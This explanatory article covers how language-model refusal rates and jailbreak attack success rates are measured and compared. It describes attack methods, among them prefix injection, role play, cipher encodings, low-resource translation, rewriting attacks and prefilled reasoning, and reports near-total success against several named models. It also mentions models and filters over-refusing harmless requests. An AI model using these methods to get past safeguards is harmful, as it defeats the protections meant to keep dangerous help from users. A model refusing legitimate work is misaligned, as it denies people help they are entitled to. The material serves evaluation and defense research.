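# Refusal rates of language models under jailbreak attacks, and why rare unsafe outputs matter

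## What a refusal rate measures

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and a model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. A jailbreak is an input that an attacker writes to get an answer the model was trained to withhold. Researchers send models large numbers of jailbreaks and report either a refusal rate or an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack got the unsafe answer. The two rates often don't add up to 100%.

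### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge, varied collection and picks up knowledge of harmful subjects in the process. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen data so that it follows instructions and behaves safely. For safety, people or other AI models compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. When a request is harmful, the preferred answer has usually been a refusal.

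A model that refuses harmful requests still contains the harmful knowledge. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters represent refusal. They averaged each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

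Some developers have moved away from flat refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) gives the usual reason, that refusal-centred training can remain shallow and brittle. OpenAI's alternative, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), rewards a model for being helpful and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. A model trained this way may answer the safe part of a borderline question that an older model would have refused entirely. Anthropic's metrics fit the same shift. Its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 gives the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests alongside the rate of over-refusal (declining legitimate requests). For such models, a falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean less safety.

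### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

A refusal is text that the model writes. Many services also put filters around the model, and a filter's block can look much like a refusal to the user. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) describe these filters, or guardrails, as safety layers around the core model in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They are typically separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

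Separate classifiers check requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on this one's answers). When they detect such a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic gave the classifiers a wide "safety margin", so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, knowing that this would block some harmless ones.

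Testers count such events differently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of early independent tests of Fable 5, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, blended the substitute answers into a single score. In jailbreak research, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a block by the provider as a refusal. This makes sense for measuring what an attacker can get out of a service, but it reveals little about the model's own training, and someone who runs a downloadable model themselves can leave the filter out.

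The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, also changes the figures. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, they measured an attack success rate of 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. A published rate therefore applies to one particular combination of model, filters, instructions and settings.

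### The two formulas

Take *N* responses to harmful requests, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 when a judge labels response *y* a refusal and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j)$$

The judge can be a list of phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and every kind makes mistakes.

For attack success the usual formula has one more moving part. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for *n* requests *q*, with up to *K* responses to each:

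$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

Here *J* is 1 when the judge finds that response *t* gives the attacker the unsafe answer, and the bracket counts a request once if the judge finds this for any of its responses. The judge looks for a refusal in one formula and harmful content in the other, and the formulas may also differ in what they count.

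Some evaluations count every response that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. *TrustLLM* (2024), a broad benchmark of model trustworthiness, does this with a classifier that has only two labels, refusing and not refusing, so its refusal rate and jailbreak success rate always sum to one. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, instead had a safety model label each response safe or unsafe, and took the majority of nine such votes.

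### Why the two rates need not sum to one

Refusing and giving harmful content are separate properties of a response, so there are four combinations.

| | Harmful content | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | Declines, then complies anyway; or declines after working out the harmful answer in its visible reasoning | Ordinary refusal |
| **Does not refuse** | Successful jailbreak | Off-topic, garbled or useless answer; safe partial answer |

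The refusal rate is the share of responses in the top row. If the judge looks for harm, the attack success rate is the share in the left column. The two rates sum to one only when the top-left and bottom-right cells contain the same number of responses, which in practice mostly happens when both are empty.

Many responses can fall in the bottom-right cell, neither refusing nor giving harmful content. *AutoJailbreak* (2024) sorted responses into harmful, off-topic and refused. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps revising the request, GPT-4 gave harmful content in 28.1% of cases, went off topic in 36.5% and refused in 35.4%. A judge that labelled responses only as refused or not refused would have put the attack's success rate at 64.6%, more than twice the harmful share. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Of 50 final answers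 from the model Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) divides the responses in this cell into irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect answers, and finds that current attacks often fail because the answers are unhelpful.

Unsafe responses that are scored as refusals get less attention. A response may open with an apology and then do what the user asked. A judge that searches for stock phrases of refusal will count it as a refusal, which is one reason Arditi and colleagues scored every response separately for refusal and safety. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before the final answer, can also produce unsafe thoughts and then refuse in the answer. Li and colleagues would count this as a successful attack, because they call a response safe only if both the thoughts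 and the answer are safe.

### The main attack vectors

An attack vector is one class of jailbreak, applied in the same way to many requests. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term for questioning styles, such as role play or false premises.

A fixed-sentence attack adds the same short text to every request, or to the start of every answer. *TrustLLM* includes "Begin with fixed sentence" among its 13 attack types, and *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) still used the *TrustLLM* jailbreak test. In this attack, the attacker supplies a sentence for the model to open its answer with, then states the harmful request. *TrustLLM* classifies this as prefix injection, a broader class. *JailBound* (2026) defines prefix injection as using a template that forces the response to start with an affirmative phrase, which disrupts the normal refusal.

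Two quite different attacks are called "chain of thought." *TrustLLM* appends a brief request for a step-by-step answer and leaves all the reasoning to the target model. The added words never change, so this is also a fixed-sentence attack. Li and colleagues use a second model to write the first lines of reasoning, phrased as though the target had already decided to help. The attacker puts those lines either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the target's response. The second placement is by far the more damaging, but it requires an interface that lets users write the beginning of the response. A finding about "chain-of-thought attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers ran.

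In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character or sets the request inside a story, a game or supposed research. Giarrusso and colleagues count role play among the most used techniques and note that attackers often combine it with others.

In an encoding attack, the attacker disguises the request with a cipher, altered spelling or a computer encoding that the model can still read. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) includes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers of deployed safeguards, and 19 of the jailbreaks use ciphers.

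In a low-resource language attack, the attacker translates the request into a language with little training text and translates the answer back. Nguyen and colleagues used Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and kept the highest-scoring of the four results.

In a rewriting attack, a model rephrases the request repeatedly until some version gets an answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' set-up, this attack could use up to 25 responses per request, while some of the attacks they compared it with used only one.

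In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian model this way and collected 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each.

### Why such attacks work

Most later work starts from the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that safety training fails in two ways.

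Wei and colleagues called the first failure mode "competing objectives". A model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict. Prefix injection does this by telling the model to begin its response with a certain sentence. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises the model for declining harmless instructions, so the model writes the sentence. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model is then more likely to continue with an answer. To check this, Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with a plain greeting, and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. They also tested a second attack, which forbids the usual phrases of refusal. When they inverted its rules, it produced no harmful answers to any request in the set.

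The other failure is "mismatched generalization", in which pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model can learn to read Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters, without seeing a harmful request in that form during safety training. It then understands such a request and does not refuse it. Attacks that use encodings, unusual output formats and, plausibly, rare languages exploit this gap.

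Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to build new attacks, which they tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests from the developers' own safety tests and on more than 96% of those in the wider evaluation. The swapped openings and inverted rules are better evidence for the explanation than these success rates, because an attack can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, since the conflict lies in what developers train for.

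Later researchers have built on the two ideas. *TrustLLM* based its classes of attack on them, and *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) followed the same approach with 300 requests in 35 attack styles. Giarrusso and colleagues still use mismatched generalization to explain encoding attacks, but they consider the scheme of Wei and colleagues narrow and sort jailbreaks into seven families, including persuasion and false claims of authority. Arditi and colleagues, who could look inside the models when Wei and colleagues could not, found that certain adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction. Li and colleagues tested 32 models of 3 to 235 billion parameters. They attribute the power of text at the start of a response partly to the weight that models give to the most recent words. They also found that reasoning ability and training methods matter more for safety than size.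 This supports the doubt about scale, but it also suggests that a more capable model can be safer if it uses its capability to reconsider a request.

### What counts as one trial

A rate also depends on whether it counts responses, requests or whole attack campaigns, where a campaign is everything one attacker tries in pursuit of a goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "attack" in "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is normally a share of requests. The paper re-examines a published comparison on Llama 2 in which one method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The first method drew 392 responses to each request, and the request counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. The second method drew only one response per request.

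Suppose four attackers each send a model the same ten harmful requests, five times each, for 200 responses in total. The judge finds six responses unsafe, and the other 194 are plain refusals. The first attacker gets three unsafe responses to request 1 and one to request 4. The second gets one to request 4, the third gets one to request 7, and the fourth gets none. A campaign succeeds if it yields at least one unsafe response.

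| Trial unit | Trials | With an unsafe answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Request | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Campaign | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The refusal rate is 97% when counted by response. Even the 30% figure depends on pooling the attackers, since the most successful one broke only two of the ten requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same kind of gap between the best single version of an attack and all tested versions together, and recommends that evaluators publish more than the best version's success rate. A defender who patches only against that version may leave requests exposed to the others, as request 7 would be here.

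## Refusal rates attack by attack, and what an average conceals

When researchers keep the harmful requests the same and change only the attack method, a model's refusal rate can fall from nearly 100% to almost nothing. In November 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI safeguards, reported one of the widest gaps. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) tested an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on as many as 99.4% of requests.

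This attack uses a fixed sentence, and it worked in every threat domain tested. An attacker who has the text doesn't need to adapt it to the request. That makes it a universal jailbreak, an attack that works reliably across many harmful requests in a domain. Someone who had seen only the figure for direct requests would have thought the model very safe.

### Three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI had found much the same in May 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's official interface. The model blocked every direct request. The researchers then tried three attacks.

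| Attack vector | Success rate | What the attacker must be able to write |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 0% | User's message |
| Public jailbreak for an older model | 100% | User's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | User's message, system prompt |
| Prefilled response | 99.6% | User's message, system prompt, start of the response |

The success rate was between 98% and 100% in every domain. The public jailbreak needs the least access and is probably the most serious of these findings. Someone had shared it on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek can't patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so the attack will keep working on them.

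Struppek and colleagues don't report how many requests they used or which judge scored the responses. A rate of 99.6% suggests at least a couple of hundred responses, since one failure in 100 would lower the rate to 99%. Ordinary judging mistakes couldn't explain a jump from 0% to 100%. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so its answers are less likely to have been compliant but useless.

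DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better against a different set of attacks. The cloud company Ubicloud tested it on jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and it scored 93.5 out of 100. The test used PAIR, a rewriting attack, and GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that weakens refusal when added to a request. Both results can be correct, because FAR.AI used three other attacks, but a buyer who relied on the 93.5 would not learn about the public jailbreak.

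### The same reasoning in two positions

FAR.AI tested one model at a time. Li and colleagues ran the same chain-of-thought attacks on all 32 of their open-weight models, using about 22,000 prompts from five public safety datasets and making 4.6 million model calls. They used Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier, to judge the responses. Two of the datasets already contained a total of 56 kinds of jailbreak, so even the runs without a chain-of-thought attack included many disguised requests.

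Li and colleagues varied only the position of the supplied reasoning. Putting it at the end of the user's message raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for models that answer at once and by 2.8 points for models that reason first. Putting it at the start of the model's response raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. For models that answer at once, that was a rise from roughly 17% to 59%. For one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

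Li and colleagues base their explanation on the format of a conversation. A chat model receives the whole exchange as one run of text, with special markers separating the user's part from its own. Training scores the model only on the text after its own marker. They argue that the model therefore treats words in that position as the start of its own answer, to continue, rather than as a request to assess. Safety training mostly covers harmful text in the user's part.

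Reasoning gave some protection. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses on one dataset, AdvBench, when it reasoned first. When it answered without reasoning first, the strongest version of the attack succeeded on 35.2% of the same requests.

Li and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial services as they were around the end of 2025. These are the rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions.

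| Service | Without attack | Chain-of-thought attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle | 40.58% | 93.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prefix completion | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

DeepSeek V3.2 appears twice because DeepSeek offered two interfaces for it. In the fill-in-the-middle interface, the user supplies text on both sides of a gap. Without a jailbreak attack, the model gave unsafe responses to 40.58% of the requests through this interface and 1.73% through the other, so the rate depends partly on the interface and not only on the model.

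The low rates at the bottom of the table need careful interpretation for the same reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefilled responses and still gave unsafe answers only 3.46% of the time, which is good evidence that a service can withstand this attack. Li and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 messages in the same format, but if the service did not continue from the supplied text, GPT-5.2 faced a weaker attack than Claude did.

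### Weak vectors differ between models

The evidence suggests that models differ in which attacks they are weakest against, so evaluators can't test one attack and skip the rest. Li and colleagues compared the 56 jailbreaks on eight models and found that role play, prompt injection (their label for a group that includes forced openings and bans on refusing) and GCG were the most effective overall. Some individual results differed sharply from this pattern. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the second safest of the 32 models in their ranking, was unusually weak against requests in Base64, which multiplied its attack success rate by 4.4. One role-play attack succeeded every time against Gemma-3-27B-IT, a Google model that also ranked in the top five.

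Multi-turn attacks can also change how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed commercial models for the technology company Cisco, using both single messages and longer conversations. The models ranked differently in the two tests and failed in different ways. Conley and Chang conclude that single-message success rates alone may not be enough for security decisions.

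*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compared 79 models by how similar their responses were. Similarity on prompts from any one harm category helped predict how often attacks would succeed in the others, and even similarity on harmless prompts helped somewhat. Models thus seem to have a general level of susceptibility, which an average over many attacks captures fairly well. But the average doesn't show whether an otherwise resistant model fails against one particular attack.

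### Two models with nearly the same average

Suppose that an evaluator tests two models with the same harmful requests under ten attack vectors, and that every response that isn't a refusal is unsafe. Model A refuses 99% of requests under nine of the vectors and 40% under the tenth. Model B refuses 93% under all ten. Their mean refusal rates are

$$\bar r_A = \frac{9 \times 99\% + 40\%}{10} = 93.1\%, \qquad \bar r_B = 93\%.$$

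Model A has the slightly better average. But an attacker who knows about the tenth vector will use it every time and succeed on 60% of requests to A. The same attacker can succeed on at most 7% of requests to B.

These rates don't settle how many requests are safe from all ten vectors. Write *f<sub>v</sub>* for the share of requests on which vector *v* succeeds, and *U* for the share on which at least one vector succeeds. Then

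$$\max_v f_v \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_v f_v\Big).$$

With 1,000 requests, B fails on 70 under each vector. If the same 70 requests fail every time, *U* is 7%. If no request fails under more than one vector, 700 requests fail and *U* is 70%. If failures under different vectors are independent, the probability that a request fails under none of the ten is 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 48%, so *U* is about 52%.

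For A, the same bounds give 60% to 69%. Model B could therefore do worse than A against an attacker who tries every attack, even though each attack alone is weak against B.

The independent case is a convenient reference point but probably not a good forecast. Some requests are easier to get answered however the attacker disguises them, which makes failures overlap and pulls *U* below 52%. But an encoding attack and a role-play attack exploit different weaknesses, so they may succeed on different requests. To measure the overlap, an evaluator has to record the result for each request under each vector, because it can't be calculated from the ten separate rates, however precise they are.

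The effect is no smaller with figures from a real test. If nine of ten attack vectors succeeded only as often as direct requests did against Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the tenth matched the best result for the fixed opening, the mean compliance rate would be 10.2%, which could make the model look moderately robust.

### Choosing a summary

An evaluator can condense the results in several ways, each of which suits a different threat.

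| Summary | Model A | Model B | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate | 6.9% | 7% | Many users whose mix of vectors stays the same |
| Worst vector | 60% | 7% | An attacker who knows the weak vector and reuses it |
| Requests broken by any vector | 60–69% | 7–70% | An attacker with one goal who tries every vector |
| Full table by vector and harm category | 10 rates per category | 10 rates per category | A threat confined to one kind of harm or one route of access |

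The mean is the right summary for some purposes. A provider that wants to forecast how many unsafe answers its service will give needs an average, weighted by how often each vector occurs in its traffic. If the tenth vector makes up a share *w* of harmful requests and the other nine make up the rest, the expected rate of unsafe answers from A is

$$(1-w)\times 1\% + w \times 60\%.$$

Model B gives unsafe answers to 7% of harmful requests, whatever the mix of attacks. Model A gives fewer unsafe answers than B as long as *w*, the tenth vector's share of harmful requests, is below about 10.2%. If that share is 1%, A gives about 15,900 unsafe answers per million harmful requests and B gives 70,000. A provider with that traffic would be right to choose A, and a report that gave only the results for the worst vector would mislead it.

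The calculation fails when attackers adapt. Once someone publishes the tenth vector, *w* can rise quickly, and the old average no longer describes current traffic. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek had already spread through social media from one model to the next. How soon *w* rises also depends on the cost of finding the vector. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates that this cost differs more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

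An unweighted mean also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds ten attacks that no longer work on any model, every model's average improves. If the list includes five variants of role play and one encoding attack, role play counts five times as much as encoding.

The worst-vector figure depends on the list too, but testing more vectors can raise it and never lower it. A low figure may only mean that nobody tried a more effective vector. The figure is also noisier than the mean because it uses only the requests for one vector, and it tends to select a vector whose result was inflated by chance. An evaluator should report it with a confidence interval.

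The share of requests broken by at least one vector is a suitable measure when a determined attacker has a single aim, such as finding one particular synthesis route. It applies only if the attacker can recognise a good answer among ten attempts, which a novice may not be able to do. It also doesn't show whether the failures come from one vector that the developer could fix or from all ten.

A full table keeps all of this, as long as the evaluator also publishes the results for single requests. Splitting the results by harm category matters because A's 60% could mean that the tenth vector succeeds on six requests in ten in every category, or that it succeeds on every request in six categories and none in the other four. But this split requires many more tests. Ten vectors and ten categories make 100 cells, and with only a few requests in each, most of the rates will be very uncertain.

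Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company's public record of safety tests, reports chemical and biological misuse separately for 54 models, as the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons. Separating the harms is useful, but a single percentage for each doesn't show whether the successful jailbreaks come from many attacks that occasionally work or from a few that usually do.

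### A composite score

The testing firm Artificial Analysis condenses its results much further. On 1 December, its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests, and the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

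A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model answers harmless requests about the same kinds of subject. The index is a mean of the two rates that gives refusal more weight. If *R* is the refusal rate on harmful requests and *C* is the compliance rate on harmless ones, an ordinary weighted mean of this kind is

$$S = wR + (1-w)C, \qquad w > \tfrac12.$$

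If *w* were 0.75, for example, a one-point gain in refusal would offset a three-point loss in compliance. Two models could then have equal scores even though one refuses more requests of every kind than the other. Buyers who care mainly about one of the two rates would do better to look at that rate directly.

A combined score also understates any collapse in refusals under attack. Suppose the adversarial test has weight *v* in the final score, and a model's refusal rate on it falls from 99% to 40%. The final score falls by only 59*v* points. If *v* is one fifth, the drop is less than 12 points, and better results on the other tests could largely make up for it.

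Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. The closed models may therefore have extra protection from filters, so the scores don't show which developer trained its model better.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues explain when a difference between two attack success rates supports a claim about the systems. They use a drug trial as an analogy. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate, nobody could conclude that the new drug is better. The two rates estimate different things, and a larger trial would not make them comparable.

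Their condition has two parts: the underlying quantities must be worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and the observed rates must measure those quantities accurately ("measurement validity").

To check whether a comparison of rates is coherent, an evaluator has to state what each rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a threat model with three components: a definition of a successful attack, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including access and resources. The evaluator also has to state how results for single responses combine into a result for each request. The Llama 2 comparison they re-examined is incoherent because it compares a rate for one try with a rate for the best of 392 tries.

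*The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that studies also differ in how often an attack must succeed on a request before they count the request as broken. A stricter threshold removes requests that the attack broke by chance, so the success rate can drop sharply even though the attack is the same. Attacks given the same number of tries may also require different amounts of effort. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some need extra models, calculations inside the target model or longer responses.

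An attack success rate can mislead when the test prompts aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category. Seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. The study that used the set had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

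It can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. The expected result is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, attacks on each of two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. For one system, it flags 76% of the unsafe answers and 16% of the safe ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the other, it flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 30% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 60%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

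The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model used as the judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They recommend that evaluators measure a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method, and correct for large differences.

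### Testing a ranking of 32 models

The ranking by Li and colleagues is a good test of these conditions because they describe their method in enough detail to check. For each model and dataset, they took the highest attack success rate across the chain-of-thought settings, then averaged these maxima over the five datasets and sorted the models by that average. GPT-OSS-20B came first, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking second and GPT-OSS-120B third.

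Much of the design is sound. Li and colleagues tested all the models on the same datasets with the same attack text, and used the same classifier to label every response. They also ran the models themselves, so differences between commercial interfaces don't affect this ranking.

The models were not all tested in the same number of settings. Those with one thinking mode were tested on the unmodified prompts and four chain-of-thought attacks. Those that can switch between answering at once and reasoning first were tested in both modes, which gave them about twice as many chances to produce a high maximum. The maximum is a fair measure for someone who runs an open-weight model and can choose the mode, but not for a company that would deploy the model only in its reasoning mode, where GPT-OSS-120B did much better on AdvBench. Both GPT-OSS models had this disadvantage, so it can't explain why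 they rank at the top. But it makes it hard to say whether Qwen3-Next, which has a single mode, belongs between them.

The ranking also doesn't match its stated aim of a worst-case comparison, because the method takes the maximum over chain-of-thought settings but averages over the 56 jailbreaks within the datasets. Gemma-3-27B-IT could therefore finish in the top five even though one role-play attack succeeded against it every time. Its rank is little guide to how safe it is against an attacker who knows that attack.

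The definition of success also varies with the kind of model. When a model shows its reasoning, an attack succeeds if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. For nine reasoning models on SorryBench, one of the five datasets, the strongest attack at the start of the response succeeded 32.5% of the time on average. Counting only final answers, the figure was 16.6%. An attacker can use harmful reasoning if the service displays it, but many services hide it.

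The judge is the hardest part to assess. Taking the majority of nine votes removes much of its random variation but usually won't correct a systematic mistake. The study doesn't report the judge's error rates for each model. The judge also comes from the same developer as the Qwen models in the ranking, and Chouldechova and colleagues note evidence that language models used as judges favour their own output. It is unknown whether that happened here.

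The ranking is much more reliable for large gaps than for the order of neighbouring models. GPT-OSS-20B and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, which both have two thinking modes, differ by up to 55 percentage points on average. Neither the number of settings nor the treatment of reasoning favours one over the other, and only a judge that graded them very unevenly could produce such a gap. But any one of these choices could reverse the order of two neighbouring models.

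## Tests of the judges that decide what counts as a refusal

Tests of jailbreak attacks can produce thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so an automatic judge usually decides which are refusals and which are successful attacks. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested one translation attack on three models and got a success rate of 96.0% from one judge and 2.7% from another. How much to trust either figure depends on how the judge works and how often human readers agree with it.

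### Four kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found four kinds of judge and no agreed standard.

A phrase-matching judge labels a response a refusal if it contains a stock expression of refusal, such as an apology or "I cannot", and otherwise counts the attack as successful. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but the labels depend entirely on which phrases are listed. One early list left out "not legal" and "not ethical", so a response that declined in those words would count as a successful attack. Researchers kept using such lists partly to compare their results with older ones.

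A trained classifier learns from responses that people have labelled, then scores or labels new ones. The classifier for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, is a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It processes the request and response together, then outputs "yes" or "no", depending on which it computes to be the more likely next word. Classifiers built for content moderation are less suitable because they look for harmful language, so they can miss a harmful answer written in neutral, technical prose.

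A rubric judge is a general language model that receives the request, the response and written criteria. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, the judge marks whether the response refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. Another method, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response relevant to each, scores them and combines the scores. The verdict can change with the wording of the criteria or the model that applies them. A safety-trained model may also refuse to grade harmful text.

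Human annotators read the request and the response and choose a label according to written rules. Researchers often treat the majority label from three annotators as the truth, although annotators also disagree and their labels depend on the rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 or above as harmful. Its annotators judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

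### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model, or 150 cases per attack. They scored the results with a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and a rubric judge (Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT criteria). These are the success counts for four of the attacks.

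| Attack, out of 150 cases | Phrase matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasion | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language attack ranks first of the eight under phrase matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge. The main reason is the kind of answer described earlier, which only translates the request back into English. Phrase matching counts it as a success because it contains no apology. The gap between phrase matching and the rubric judge persisted when Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times without an attack, with success rates of 100% and 50% respectively.

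Neither judge is consistently stricter than the other. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, where the rubric judge found 56, but it found 94 for the language attack, where the rubric judge found 4. An evaluator therefore couldn't convert one judge's rates into the other's by scaling them up or down.

The study used only 50 requests and small, mostly old models. Nguyen and colleagues had no human reference labels, so the table shows that the judges disagree but not which is right. They found the translations by reading 50 final responses from Vicuna under the language attack, but a separate scoring model had picked those 50 from four candidates per request, and the paper doesn't fully specify which candidates each judge received. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, and that attack did best when Qwen3-30B was the judge. These limits are good reasons to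 ignore small differences in the table, but they are much less likely to explain a drop from 144 to 4.

### Agreement with human readers

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on responses that people had labelled. To keep the comparison fair, Mu ran all the rubric judges on the same "uncensored" model, which was less likely to refuse to grade. On a set of 400 responses that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES and that dataset have the same creators, which might have helped JADES, but it also came first on a second dataset.

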